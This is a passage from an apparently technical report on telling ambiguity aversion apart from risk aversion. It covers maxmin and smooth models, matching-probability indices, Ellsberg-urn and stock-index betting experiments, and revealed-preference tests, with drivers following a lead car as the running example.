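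The purchases don't reveal the set of priors, however. Someone who considers every possible split of the 2/3, and puts three quarters of the weight on the worst case and one quarter on the best, would buy the same securities.

**Offering hedges** can separate ambiguity aversion from risk aversion only if the payoffs are in the right form. Suppose a person can divide 100 dollars between red and black in Urn I and receives whatever they put on the colour drawn. Splitting the money evenly guarantees 50 dollars, which appeals both to an ambiguity-averse person and to a risk-averse person who thinks the colours are equally likely. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) notes that risk aversion and a taste for diversification coincide under expected utility.

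*Elicitation of ambiguous beliefs with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019) avoids this by paying in lottery tickets, each of which adds a fixed amount to the chance of winning one prize. The person bets a share $x$ of the tickets on an event and the rest against it. Their chance of winning is $xq$ if the event happens and $(1-x)(1-q)$ if it doesn't, where $q$ sets the odds. Because the person either wins the prize or doesn't, the curvature of their utility can't affect the choice, as in Ellsberg's bets.

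A person who assigns probability $p$ to the event has an overall chance of winning of $pxq + (1-p)(1-x)(1-q)$. This is linear in $x$, so they put everything on one side unless $p = 1-q$, when they are indifferent between all values of $x$. A maxmin person with priors on both sides of $1-q$ strictly prefers to put the share $1-q$ on the event, which makes the chance of winning the same whether or not the event happens.

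Suppose the event is that the leader brakes, and $q$ is 0.5. If a maxmin driver's priors for braking range from 0 to 0.6, the lowest chance of winning is 0 with everything on braking, 0.20 with everything on holding speed and 0.25 with an even split, so the driver prefers the even split. A driver who knows that the probability of braking is 0.3 and wants the best chance of winning puts everything on holding speed, which gives a chance of 0.35.

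The driver who uses CVaR at level 0.5 doesn't care how the tickets are divided in this bet, because the chance of losing is always at least 0.65 and so the worst half of cases are all losses. The observer can avoid this by giving everyone a 50 per cent chance of winning to start with and letting the tickets add to it. The chance of losing is then at most 0.35 for this driver, who puts all the tickets on holding speed to minimise it. The maxmin driver still splits the tickets evenly, so the observer can tell the two apart without any announcement.

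The observer can find the range of probabilities over which the person splits their tickets by varying the odds. Schmidt proves that, for a maxmin person, this range equals the set of priors. For multiplier preferences, other variational preferences and the smooth model, it lies inside the range of probabilities the person considers but may be narrower. A narrow range can therefore mean that the person has precise beliefs or is only mildly averse to ambiguity.

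The method of payment can spoil the test. Schmidt pays for one randomly selected bet to try to stop people from hedging one bet with another. But Dembo and colleagues warn that someone who considers all the bets together can treat the random selection as a hedge, much as the driver did with the coin toss between tasks A and B.

Changing the stakes shows which form a person's caution takes, but not whether it comes from aversion to risk or to ambiguity. When all costs fall to a tenth, the drivers with multiplier preferences and exponential utility change their choices in the same way, and the other three don't change theirs. Adding a toll that the driver pays whatever happens should not change any of the five drivers' choices. If it does change a person's choices, the observer still can't conclude that their attitude to risk depends on how well off they are. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity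 Attitudes* (2024) describes people who become less averse to ambiguity as their baseline level of utility rises. A person who bets more on uncertain events after a pay rise could have become less averse to risk, to ambiguity or to both.

**Giving information** works more slowly than an announcement. As evidence about the leader accumulates, the maxmin driver's gaps in tasks A and B converge. The gaps of someone who already knows the probability don't change, but those of a risk-averse person who starts with a wrong belief do. If this person uses CVaR at level 0.8 and their belief falls from 0.5 to 0.3, their gap shrinks from 0.625 to 0.375 in task A and from 0.375 to 0.125 in task B. Both gaps fall by 0.25, so they don't converge. Even when a driver's gaps do converge, the driver may have learned more about the leader or may only have become less anxious.

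| Change | What it separates | What it leaves confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the probabilities | Ambiguity aversion from risk aversion | Risk aversion and distrust of the announcement, unless the announced figure varies |
| Move the bad outcome to another event | Caution from a single belief without caution | Risk and ambiguity aversion, unless the person knows the probability of some event |
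| Offer hedges in lottery tickets | Several priors from one | The range of beliefs and the strength of ambiguity aversion |
| Change the stakes | Maxmin and CVaR from multiplier preferences and exponential utility | Risk and ambiguity aversion |
| Give information | A known probability from one that the person is still learning | Better information and a calmer attitude |

Suspicion that the other side can influence the odds, a wariness that Al-Najjar and Weinstein see behind Ellsberg's choices, can confound every row.

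### Treating equally likely events alike

Observers who can't change the task can still look for evidence in a set of priors they have already fitted. A person who knows the probabilities and cares only about the size and likelihood of each cost is indifferent to swapping the costs of two equally likely events. Dembo and colleagues use the same condition for three equally likely states, where expected utility and many of its rivals satisfy it. For a set of priors, the condition means that exchanging the two events' probabilities in every prior leaves the set unchanged.

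In the simulator of Singh and colleagues, the leader did nothing, accelerated or decelerated with probability 0.3 each, so a driver's fitted set of probability distributions should be symmetric across these three manoeuvres. Driver 2's set fails this test because its probability of deceleration ranges from about 0.5 to 0.85. If the set were symmetric, every distribution in it would also have to give at least about 0.5 to both acceleration and doing nothing, for an impossible total of about 1.5 or more. Driver 5's set also fails because it combines a very low probability of deceleration with a wide range for acceleration. Driver 4's set shows no noticeable bias and passes.

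Singh and colleagues describe driver 2 as highly risk-averse. Taken at face value, the fitted set shows that risk aversion with correct beliefs can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't establish ambiguity aversion, because driver 2 may have been risk-averse with a mistaken belief. Someone who thinks the leader decelerates with probability 0.63 and averages over the worst 74 per cent of cases can give deceleration a weight of up to $0.63/0.74 \approx 0.85$. The other manoeuvres together can get at most $0.37/0.74 = 0.5$, so deceleration gets at least 0.5. This range of 0.5 to 0.85 matches driver 2's without any ambiguity.

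A wrong cost model could have the same effect. The model that Singh and colleagues fitted penalises the driver for being closer than 2.5 metres and for every metre beyond that. It has no term for a driver who stays well back out of habit or finds a long gap more comfortable, so a high probability of deceleration is one of the few ways it can account for such a driver. The asymmetry could also come from fitting noise, which the observer could test for by refitting the model with a symmetric set. If predictions for the test minute are no worse, the asymmetry was probably noise.

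Passing the check is less informative than failing it. A person who knows nothing about the three manoeuvres has no reason to think one more likely than another, so an ambiguity-averse person could easily have a symmetric set.

A similar check works for events that are not equally likely. Take a driver with priors from 0.2 to 0.6 and a leader that brakes with probability 0.3, and compare two uncertain costs:

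| | Leader brakes | Leader holds speed | Average cost | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cost | 21 | 12 | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| Second cost | 0 | 21 | 14.7 | 16.8 |

Under the true probabilities, both options have the same average, but the second is more spread out. A risk-averse person who knew the probabilities would prefer the first, but this driver prefers the second. *On the Coherent Risk Measure Representations in the Discrete Probability Spaces* (2014) cites a theorem by Leitner that a coherent risk measure can be built from CVaRs at different levels if and only if it never assigns lower risk to the more spread-out of two options with the same average. No combination of CVaRs can therefore reproduce these priors. The range from 0 to 0.6 meets the condition because it comes from CVaR at level 0.5.

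### The scale of utility in the smooth model

In the smooth model, the parameter $a$ in $\varphi(x) = -e^{-ax}$ measures ambiguity aversion separately from beliefs, but its value depends on the scale the observer chooses for utility. Choices between gambles with known probabilities determine utility except for its zero point and unit. Giving the best and worst outcomes utilities of 1 and 0 therefore describes the same attitude to risk as giving them 100 and 0. Since $\varphi$ is applied to these utilities, an observer who multiplies them all by 100 must divide $a$ by 100 to describe the same choices. Dembo and colleagues note that in the portfolio experiment they analyse, the two parameters enter only as a product.

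The smooth driver with $a = 5$, for instance, keeps a gap of 0.56 in task A. An observer who halves every cost so that the two cost weights sum to 1 finds $a = 10$ for the same driver. The parameter $\theta$ in multiplier preferences also depends on the scale of utility. Strzalecki proves that it must change in proportion to utility, so a person whose $\theta$ is 1.2 when 100 dollars counts as 1 has a $\theta$ of 120 when 100 dollars counts as 100.

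This matters most for comparisons between people. Suppose two people have utility $-e^{-\rho x}$ for an amount of money $x$, where $\rho$ measures risk aversion. The first has $\rho = 0.1$ and $a = 2$, and the second has $\rho = 0.4$ and $a = 1$, so the first seems more averse to ambiguity. Some economists would instead write the utility as $-e^{-\rho x}/\rho$, which describes the same choices if $a$ is multiplied by $\rho$. The values of $a$ are then 0.2 and 0.4, so the second person seems more averse.

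An observer can avoid the problem by reporting a quantity that doesn't depend on the scale, such as a matching probability, the known chance of winning that the person finds exactly as good as a bet on the ambiguous event. Suppose the smooth driver thinks the braking probability is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6, and bets that the leader will brake. With $a = 5$ and a prize worth 1 unit of utility, the matching probability is

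$$-\frac{1}{5} \log\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-3}\Bigr) \approx 0.13$$

against 0.3 for someone neutral towards ambiguity. Writing the same prize as 2 units and $a$ as 2.5 gives 0.13 again. A different prize that is really worth twice as much to the driver would lower the matching probability to 0.07, so comparisons between people still require a decision about which prizes to treat as equivalent.

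## What do experiments with bets on known and unknown probabilities show?

An observer of drivers has to use the same gap to infer both how much a driver dislikes collisions and how the driver treats an unknown probability. Betting experiments avoid the first problem by offering the same prize for a bet on an event of unknown probability and a bet with a known chance of winning. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to work out how much the person wants the prize.

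### Matching probabilities

To find the matching probability $m(E)$ of an event $E$, an experimenter varies the known chance until the person likes it exactly as much as the bet on the event. Suppose the prize is 20 euros. Let winning nothing have utility 0, and write $W(E)$ for the weight the person gives to the event and $w(m)$ for the weight they give to a known probability $m$. At the matching probability,

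$$W(E)\,U(20) = w(m)\,U(20)$$

The utility of the prize cancels, so the matching probability does not depend on the curvature of $U$. For example, a person with $U(x) = x$ values a bet that pays 20 euros if a fair coin lands heads at 10 euros, and a person with $U(x) = \sqrt{x}$ values it at 5. But if both think an event is as likely as heads and don't mind ambiguity, both have a matching probability of 0.5 for that event.

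The function $w$ accounts for the fact that people distort known probabilities too. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that people respond less to changes in probability the further the probability is from 0 or 1. Matching probabilities compare an unknown probability with a known one, so they measure only the effect that ambiguity adds to this distortion. For a maxmin person who does not distort known probabilities, $m(E)$ is the lowest probability of $E$ in the set of priors. In the smooth model, by contrast, $m(E)$ depends on the size of the prize.

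Matching probabilities still reflect both a person's beliefs and their attitude to ambiguity. Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, imagine someone who would rather bet that the copper price will rise tomorrow than that a coin will land heads. This person may like ambiguity, or may think that copper is likely to rise. An experimenter can assume that people have no reason to favour red over black in Ellsberg's Urn I, but can't make the same kind of assumption about whether copper will rise or a car will brake.

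### Two indices that cancel unknown beliefs

Baillon and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Econometrica* in 2018, remove beliefs by asking about several events that together cover every possibility. Suppose the leading car will brake, accelerate or hold its speed, and a person gives these matching probabilities:

| Single event | Matching probability | The other two events together | Matching probability |
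|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 0.20 | Accelerates or holds speed | 0.60 |
| Accelerates | 0.15 | Brakes or holds speed | 0.65 |
| Holds speed | 0.40 | Brakes or accelerates | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.25 | Average | 0.55 |

If the person were neutral towards ambiguity, their matching probabilities would be ordinary probabilities. The matching probabilities of the three single events would add up to 1 and average $1/3$. Each event belongs to two of the pairs, so those of the pairs would add up to 2 and average $2/3$. These averages are the same whether the person thinks braking is almost certain or almost impossible, so the observer does not need to know what they believe.

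Write $\bar m_s$ for the average over single events and $\bar m_c$ for the average over pairs. The index of ambiguity aversion is

$$b = 1 - \bar m_c - \bar m_s$$

which is zero for a neutral person, positive for an ambiguity-averse one and negative for an ambiguity-seeking one. In the example it is $1 - 0.55 - 0.25 = 0.20$. The second index measures *insensitivity*, a tendency to treat events of different likelihood too much alike:

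$$a = 3\left(\tfrac{1}{3} - (\bar m_c - \bar m_s)\right)$$

For a neutral person, adding a second event to a bet raises the matching probability by $1/3$ on average. Here it rises by only 0.30, which gives an insensitivity of 0.10. Someone who treated every bet as fifty-fifty would have an insensitivity of 1 and an aversion of 0.

For a maxmin person, $b$ is the average width of the probability ranges that the set of priors gives to the events. The highest probability in each range is 1 minus the matching probability of the event's complement. The person in the table therefore puts braking between 0.20 and 0.40, accelerating between 0.15 and 0.35, and holding speed between 0.40 and 0.60, so each range has a width of 0.20.

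Economists often read $a$ as the amount of ambiguity a person perceives. This is right in a special case that *Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) calls the $\varepsilon$-contamination model. The person starts from one distribution $Q$ and considers every mixture $(1-\varepsilon)Q + \varepsilon T$, where $T$ can be any distribution. Then $a = \varepsilon$, which is the size of the set. For other sets, the reading can be badly wrong. In Ellsberg's three-colour urn, a maxmin person who thinks every mix of black and yellow possible has matching probabilities of $1/3$, 0 and 0 for red, black and yellow. The matching probabilities for the pairs are $1/3$ for red or black, $1/3$ for red or yellow, and $2/3$ for black or yellow. The aversion index is 0.44 but the insensitivity index $a$ is 0, although the person knows nothing about how the 60 black and yellow balls divide.

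The indices also depend on how the experimenter divides up the possibilities. Baillon and colleagues number the balls in this urn from 1 to 90, starting with the red balls, and replace the events "black" and "yellow" with "odd and not red" and "even and not red". Red and the two new events each have a known probability of $1/3$, so both indices are zero, even though the person and the urn are the same.

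### Beliefs that count differently by source

Abdellaoui and co-authors (2011) dealt with unknown beliefs by measuring them. Their source method assumes that a person has a single subjective probability $P(E)$ for every event, but weighs it by a function that depends on where the uncertainty comes from:

$$W(E) = w_{\text{source}}\bigl(P(E)\bigr)$$

A person can then think that red has a probability of 0.5 in both of Ellsberg's urns, give it a weight of 0.5 in Urn II and only 0.4 in Urn I, and prefer to bet on Urn II for either colour. Ellsberg's choices rule out a single probability only if equal probabilities must get equal weight.

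According to Baillon and colleagues, applying this method to natural events requires measuring beliefs, utilities and event weights separately, then fitting curves. Their own indices require six matching probabilities. The two approaches always agree on aversion, and in an experiment with Dutch students they agreed exactly on insensitivity in 91 per cent of cases.

In that experiment, 104 students bet on how far the Amsterdam stock index would move during the session, which lasted about 25 minutes. Those without time pressure were, if anything, slightly ambiguity-seeking, with an aversion index of about $-0.07$ and insensitivity of about 0.15. A second group had 25 seconds for each choice in the first part. Their aversion was no different from the first group's, but their insensitivity rose to 0.34, then fell again when the time limit was removed. Baillon and colleagues take this as evidence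 that insensitivity reflects how well people understand a situation, while aversion reflects how much they dislike it. A driver has much less than 25 seconds to choose a gap, so insensitivity may be stronger on the road than in most experiments with bets.

### How common is ambiguity aversion?

Students in laboratory experiments are not representative of people in general. In *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016) measured matching probabilities for Ellsberg urns in a broad sample. They found both ambiguity aversion and insensitivity. People with higher insensitivity were less likely to own shares or a private business, while aversion was only weakly related to owning shares.

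The most detailed evidence on a natural event comes from von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025), in *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*. In six waves from 2018 to 2021, they offered 2,177 people from a representative Dutch panel a possible 20 euros for bets on the Amsterdam stock index. The bets concerned what an investment of 1,000 euros would be worth after six months:

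| Value after six months | Frequency, 1999–2019 | Average matching probability | Average for the complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,100 euros | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Below 950 euros | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| From 950 to 1,100 euros | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The values for each event and its complement add up to less than 1, which indicates ambiguity aversion on average. The aversion is slight, with an index of 0.07 calculated from the averages. The insensitivity index is 0.78.

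These figures are a problem for maxmin. Any prior in the set gives the three events probabilities that add up to 1, and the lowest probability of each event across the set can't exceed what that prior gives it. A maxmin person's matching probabilities for the three events therefore add up to at most 1, whatever the set of priors. If everyone in the sample were a maxmin person, the averages would also add up to at most 1, but they add up to 1.28.

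Careless answers explain part of the excess. In a typical wave, 55 per cent of people at least once made the error of valuing a bet more highly than another bet that wins in all the same cases and some others. Someone who chose at random would have matching probabilities of about 0.5, and a sum of 1.5. Even if 30 per cent of the sample chose at random, the rest would still need an average sum of about 1.19 to produce the observed average.

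Von Gaudecker and colleagues fitted a model that separates such errors from attitudes. It does not allow an insensitivity above 1 and treats answers that would imply it as mistakes. Average insensitivity then falls to 0.58, while average aversion stays at 0.07. The median respondent behaves as follows when choosing between a bet on the stock index and a known chance equal to their own belief:

| Subjective probability of the event | Matching probability | Chance of choosing the ambiguous bet |
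|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 36% |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 1% |

Maxmin predicts ambiguity aversion in every row, but the median person seeks ambiguity in the first row, avoids it slightly in the second and strongly in the third.

People also differ a great deal. Averaged over likely and unlikely events, between a quarter and a half of the measurements showed ambiguity seeking. The researchers sorted people into four types, each making up 20 to 30 per cent of the sample. One type behaves almost as if the probabilities were known. Two are highly insensitive, one of them clearly ambiguity-averse and the other slightly ambiguity-seeking. People of the fourth type choose so erratically that their answers reveal little about ambiguity.

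Alpha-maxmin can describe the averages better than maxmin. If the set of priors has the $\varepsilon$-contamination form and $\alpha$ is the weight on the best case, as before, then

$$a = \varepsilon, \qquad b = \varepsilon\,(1 - 2\alpha)$$

A maxmin person has $\alpha = 0$, so the two indices should be equal. With the fitted averages of 0.07 and 0.58, $\alpha$ is about 0.44. The average respondent would then consider a wide range of probabilities and give the best case almost as much weight as the worst. We can infer little about any one person from these averages, and some members of the ambiguity-averse type may be much closer to maxmin.

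Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann point out that many applications, from explaining the low take-up of free genetic tests to modelling climate policy, assume that everyone dislikes ambiguity. The Dutch data suggest that an observer who makes this assumption will get the direction of the preference wrong for a large minority of people, and for most people if the event is unlikely.

### Rare events and losses

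In *Belief hedges*, Baillon and colleagues recommend using the indices only for events that a person gives a probability between 0.05 and 0.95, because attitudes to rarer events are irregular. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu (2018), in *Zooming in on ambiguity attitudes*, studied rare events in an experiment where people could win or lose 300 euros. People gave very unlikely events too much weight, especially when an event was presented on its own rather than as part of a larger one. A collision is a rare event, so the weight a driver gives it may depend on whether they think of it separately or as one of many things that could go wrong.

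The pattern reverses for losses. According to Baillon and colleagues, people tend to avoid ambiguity when a loss is unlikely and seek it when a loss is likely, with more seeking than avoidance overall. *Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019) describes a test by Ho, Keller and Keltyka in which 40 MBA students judged investments against a target return of 16 per cent. When the choice concerned losses, 59 per cent preferred the ambiguous option. With so few people, that majority could easily be due to chance, so the test is weak evidence for the broader pattern.

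The models of drivers in this report all concern losses. Suppose a driver has a collision weight of 1, believes that the leader brakes with probability 0.3, and has an insensitivity of 0.6 and an aversion of 0. The driver treats an event of probability $P$ like a known probability of $0.3 + 0.4P$. In task A, braking is the worse event and gets a weight of 0.42, so the driver chooses a gap of 0.42. In task B, holding speed is the worse event. It has probability 0.7 and gets a weight of 0.58, so braking gets the remaining 0.42 and the driver chooses the same gap.

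This driver passes the test for a single belief, since moving the bad outcome from one event to the other does not change the gap. The observer would conclude that the driver overestimates the first leader's 0.3 probability of braking. But behind a leader that brakes 70 per cent of the time, the driver would act on a probability of 0.58 and seem to underestimate braking. The observer needs to see the driver behind leaders with different braking habits to recognize insensitivity. An observer who sees only one leader and assumes that the driver acts on the true probability will infer a collision weight of 1.69 from the gap of 0.42 behind the first leader, or 0.59 from the gap behind the second.

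### Suspicion and comparison

People may avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn because they suspect the experimenter of filling it with losing balls. In *The Descriptive and Predictive Adequacy of Theories of Decision Making Under Uncertainty/Ambiguity*, Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2008) removed this suspicion with a bingo blower, a glass-sided box in which a fan keeps table-tennis balls in constant motion. Participants can see all the balls, but the movement prevents them from counting each colour unless there are only a few balls. A tube ejects one ball at random, and neither the participant nor the experimenter can influence which.

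Hey and colleagues used bets on the colour of a ball to compare theories. They judged each theory by how well it described and predicted choices. They also took its simplicity into account, because a theory that contains expected utility as a special case can never fit the data worse than expected utility does. In a 2008 draft, they concluded that the more elegant theories did worse than simple rules of thumb.

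In the version of this study published in 2010, maxmin, alpha-maxmin and maxmax expected utility were all among the best models overall. Maxmax scores each act by its *highest* expected utility over the set of priors. If the most optimistic model does about as well as the most pessimistic one, the results can't show that people generally guard against the worst case. Some people may be cautious and others hopeful, or models with many free weights, such as Choquet expected utility, may fit noise. Baillon and colleagues suspect that three colours already give such models too much freedom, and note later work in which the source method was restrictive enough.

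Suspicion is one case of a more general worry that somebody else knows the odds. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen argues that the typical Ellsberg experiment makes people feel like the less informed party, a position it is sensible to avoid. When Chen removed the difference in information but kept the ambiguity, people preferred the ambiguous bet. This supports Al-Najjar and Weinstein's view that people make Ellsberg's choices by applying a good habit where it doesn't belong. The habit often makes sense in driving, though, because the driver in front knows more than the driver behind about when the front car will brake.

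Comparing two bets may also create some of the aversion to unknown probabilities that experiments find. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky reported in 1995 that people priced a bet on an urn with unknown contents well below a bet on one with known contents when they saw both, but not when they saw only one. Finding a matching probability always involves such a comparison. A driver following an erratic car has no predictable car to compare it with, so experiments with bets could overstate the driver's aversion.

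### Compound lotteries

A bet on an unknown urn can feel like a gamble in two stages, in which chance first determines the contents of the urn and then the colour of the ball. Perhaps people dislike two-stage gambles even if they know all the probabilities. Halevy (2007), whose instructions Hey and colleagues quote, tested this with four boxes of ten chips each, red or black:

- Box 1 holds five chips of each colour.
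- Box 2 holds an unknown number of each.
- For box 3, someone draws a ticket numbered from 0 to 10, and the number determines how many chips are red.
- For box 4 there are only two tickets, 0 and 10, so all the chips have the same colour.

The overall chance of drawing red is one half in boxes 1, 3 and 4. A maxmin person who works out these chances correctly treats the three boxes alike and avoids only box 2.

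The smooth model can give a different answer if the person applies $\varphi$ to the first stage of a gamble even when they know its probabilities. Take $\varphi(x) = -e^{-x}$ and a prize worth 1 unit of utility. A bet on red is then worth as much as a known chance of winning of 0.50 for box 1, 0.45 for box 3 and 0.38 for box 4. If the person thinks that every number of red chips in box 2 is equally likely, a bet on red from that box is also worth 0.45. Attitudes to ambiguity and to two-stage gambles should then be correlated.

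Halevy found a tight association: people who treated the two-stage boxes like box 1 were usually neutral towards the unknown box as well. Later experiments confirmed the link, but Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015) found that it was much weaker than Halevy had reported. Some people evidently handle two-stage gambles well and still dislike unknown probabilities.

The strength of the link matters for a helper in a car. If a driver is cautious because they find it hard to combine probabilities, the helper can combine them into an overall chance of braking. If the driver is cautious because nobody knows the probabilities, that calculation would rest on guesses and may not reassure them.

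Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024), in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?*, surveyed 69 studies and found four ways of producing an ambiguous urn: the experimenter fills it, another participant fills it, or its contents come from a compound lottery or from random numbers found in nature. A participant who knows how the compound lottery works faces no ambiguity in the strict sense, so aversion to that urn could be a dislike of two-stage gambles.

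### When random payment becomes a hedge

Experimenters usually ask many questions and pay for one, chosen at random, so that people don't become richer during the experiment. This lets people hedge across questions, which can completely hide their ambiguity aversion. Suppose a maxmin person puts the share of red balls in Urn I between 0.4 and 0.6. They choose twice between a known 45 per cent chance of winning and a bet on Urn I, once with the bet on red and once with it on black. If they consider the questions separately, each bet on the urn is worth 0.4 to them, and they choose the known chance both times. If they consider the questions together, they bet on the urn both times, because this gives them a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contains, and they look as if they don't mind ambiguity.

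Baillon, Halevy and Li describe this problem in *Randomize at your own Risk*. They also ask whether it matters which is resolved first, the random draw or the ambiguous event.

The design behind the two indices is particularly vulnerable to hedging because it includes a bet on the complement of every event. A person who hedged perfectly would have an aversion index of zero, so the payment method could explain part of the low aversion in experiments with natural events. To make hedging less likely, von Gaudecker and colleagues had a random number generator select the question for payment before people made any choices, and showed the selection only as a meaningless string of characters.

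*Randomization and ambiguity perception* (2025) explains why it might matter whether the randomization comes before or after the ambiguous event. Randomizing afterwards smooths the payoffs over the possible outcomes, whereas randomizing beforehand doesn't smooth them and makes more ambiguous events relevant to what the person may receive. In the paper's model, thinking about many ambiguous events takes effort and people prefer not to add to them, so they have no reason to treat an early random draw as a hedge.

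Schmidt's mixing bets use people's taste for hedging as the measurement, by letting them divide their lottery tickets between an event and its complement. In a pilot, 43 people could win 10 euros. An urn held 90 balls, of which 30 were blue and an unknown number, from 0 to 60, had dots. To keep the task simple, Schmidt offered only three options: bet everything on the event, bet everything against it, or take a mixture whose chance of winning did not depend on the event.

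About 45 per cent of the participants chose the mixture at two or more different odds for a dotted ball, which a person with a single belief has no reason to do. But about 15 per cent did so for a blue ball, whose probability they knew. Some people evidently mix out of confusion or for its own sake, so the share who revealed several priors for the dotted ball may be closer to 30 per cent. Mixing was almost as common for a bet on whether another participant had cooperated in a game. It became less common for the dotted ball after participants had seen ten draws.

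A person who doesn't mix may have a single belief or may like ambiguity, and the method can't distinguish the two. Random payment is also a problem here, because someone who bets everything on the event at one set of odds and everything against it at another has hedged across questions and has less reason to mix within each one. As with the urn bets, this hedging would make people look less averse to ambiguity than they are.

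### Stability and the link with risk aversion

A single measurement of a person's attitude to ambiguity predicts later measurements poorly, at least in the raw figures. In the Dutch panel, the correlation between an early wave and a later one was only 0.25 for ambiguity aversion and 0.36 for insensitivity. In the student experiment, the correlations between two parts of the same session were between 0.70 and 0.89, but people who carried the same mood or misunderstanding through the session could have raised them.

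A low correlation between waves can mean that people change or that each measurement is noisy. Von Gaudecker and colleagues separated the two by using a second early wave to identify the stable part of the first, which removes noise that is unrelated between waves. The corrected coefficients were between 0.95 and 0.99, so attitudes were almost perfectly stable and single measurements were mostly noise. Someone with an aversion index of 0.60 in one wave, close to the top of the range, had a predicted index of only 0.18 in a later one. The raw correlations for risk aversion are about as low, between 0.13 and 0.48 in large studies.

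Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion are related. The curvature of utility can't produce this relationship by itself, because it doesn't affect matching probabilities. In the Dutch panel, the nearly neutral type, who treated unknown probabilities almost like known ones, were the least risk-averse. The ambiguity-averse type were the most risk-averse once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Skill with numbers may explain part of this, because the nearly neutral type also had the most education and the highest numeracy. Even among people with similar wealth and risk aversion, the types predicted investments, and the ambiguity-averse type held the least risky portfolios.

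Von Gaudecker and colleagues also asked their panel to bet on the temperature of the coming winter. After the correction for noise, aversion carried over fully from the stock market to the weather, but insensitivity did so less well. People seem to have one general attitude to ambiguity, but their ability to tell likely from unlikely events seems to depend on the subject. If the same is true of driving, an observer could measure a driver's aversion with bets but would have to measure insensitivity on the road.

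## Which models fit a person's choices across many budgets?

Matching probabilities can measure a person's attitude to ambiguity but not how much the person values money, because utility cancels out. To study both at once, economists let people divide money among assets at many prices. Each asset, known as an Arrow security, pays one token if a particular state occurs and nothing otherwise. Someone who holds 20 securities for state 1 and 15 for state 3 receives 20 tokens if state 1 occurs and 15 if state 3 occurs.

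A *revealed preference test* checks whether any utility function of a given kind could have produced all of a person's choices. The observer can test for expected utility, for example, without assuming that utility is logarithmic or exponential.

### Choices that no utility function fits

Suppose a person has 100 tokens to spend on two securities. At prices of 1 and 2, they buy 20 units of the first security and 40 of the second. At prices of 2 and 1, they buy 40 and 20. At the first prices, the second portfolio would have cost only 80, so they could have bought it and had 20 tokens left to spend. Their choice implies they prefer the first portfolio. But at the second prices, the first portfolio would also have cost 80, which implies the opposite. No utility function that rises with the payoffs can fit both choices.

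A person's choices can also contradict each other through a longer cycle, in which the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Economists call the absence of such cycles the generalized axiom of revealed preference. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a person's choices satisfy this axiom, some increasing utility function fits them all (Echenique 2019, *New developments in revealed preference theory*).

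Real people usually contradict themselves at least once in a long series of choices, so researchers also measure how serious the contradictions are. Their usual measure is the critical cost-efficiency index, a consistency score between 0 and 1. It is the largest $e$ for which some utility function $U$ satisfies

$$U(x^i) \ge U(x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad p^i \cdot x \le e\,(p^i \cdot x^i)$$

for every choice $x^i$ at prices $p^i$. In other words, the chosen portfolio only has to beat those that cost at most a share $e$ of the budget. The person above scores 0.80. If each budget were 80 tokens instead of 100, each portfolio would only just afford the other, and the person could be indifferent between them. One can read the score as saying that they wasted up to 20 per cent of their money through inconsistency.

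The same score works for narrower classes of utility function, such as expected utility or maxmin. A narrower class can never score higher than a broader one that contains it, so the drop in score measures how much the extra restriction worsens the fit.

### Separating beliefs from the value of money

A person who maximizes expected utility buys securities until

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \frac{\mu_1}{\mu_2} \cdot \frac{u'(x_1)}{u'(x_2)}$$

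where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the probabilities of the two states and $u'$ is the extra utility from one more token. A single choice therefore reveals only the product of the odds and the ratio of marginal utilities, but several choices together can separate the two.

Take a maxmin person with logarithmic utility, whose priors for red in Ellsberg's Urn I range from 0.4 to 0.6. They would choose these payoffs at these relative prices:

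| Payoff if red | Payoff if black | Price of red divided by price of black |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 3 |
| 20 | 40 | 3 |
| 10 | 40 | 6 |
| 20 | 10 | 1/3 |
| 40 | 20 | 1/3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1/6 |

Multiplying the first two price ratios and dividing by the third cancels the marginal utilities and leaves odds of $9/6 = 1.5$, or a probability of 0.6 for red. The same calculation with the last three rows gives odds of $2/3$, or a probability of 0.4. These probabilities are the two ends of the set of priors, and the observer has recovered them without knowing the utility function. Dividing the first price ratio by 1.5 shows that one more token is worth twice as much to the person at 10 tokens as at 20.

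This works only if a token is worth the same whichever colour comes up. If tokens were worth $k$ times as much when the ball was red, every price ratio would be $k$ times as large, and the observer would attribute the difference to the odds. The observer would still notice that the odds change when red becomes the better-paying colour, but would place the set of priors in the wrong range. The driver's collision weight causes this problem because it affects the cost only if the leader brakes.

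Recorded payoffs seldom match up as neatly as in the table. In 2015, Echenique and Kota Saito found a condition that covers the general case. The observer lists pairs of purchases, with the larger purchase first in each pair. The condition applies to any list in which each budget and each state appears as often among the larger purchases as among the smaller ones, which makes the beliefs cancel. For each pair, the observer divides the price of the larger purchase by the price of the smaller one. The product of these ratios must be at most 1, because a risk-averse person buys more only of what is cheaper. A single prior with risk-averse expected utility fits the choices if and only if every such list passes.

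Chambers, Echenique and Saito (2016), in *Testing theories of financial decision making*, derived a similar condition for maxmin when there are two states. In that case, only the two ends of the range of priors matter, and the observer can tell which end applies from which state pays less. With three or more states, a set of priors can have many corners, and they found no equally general condition for risk-averse people.

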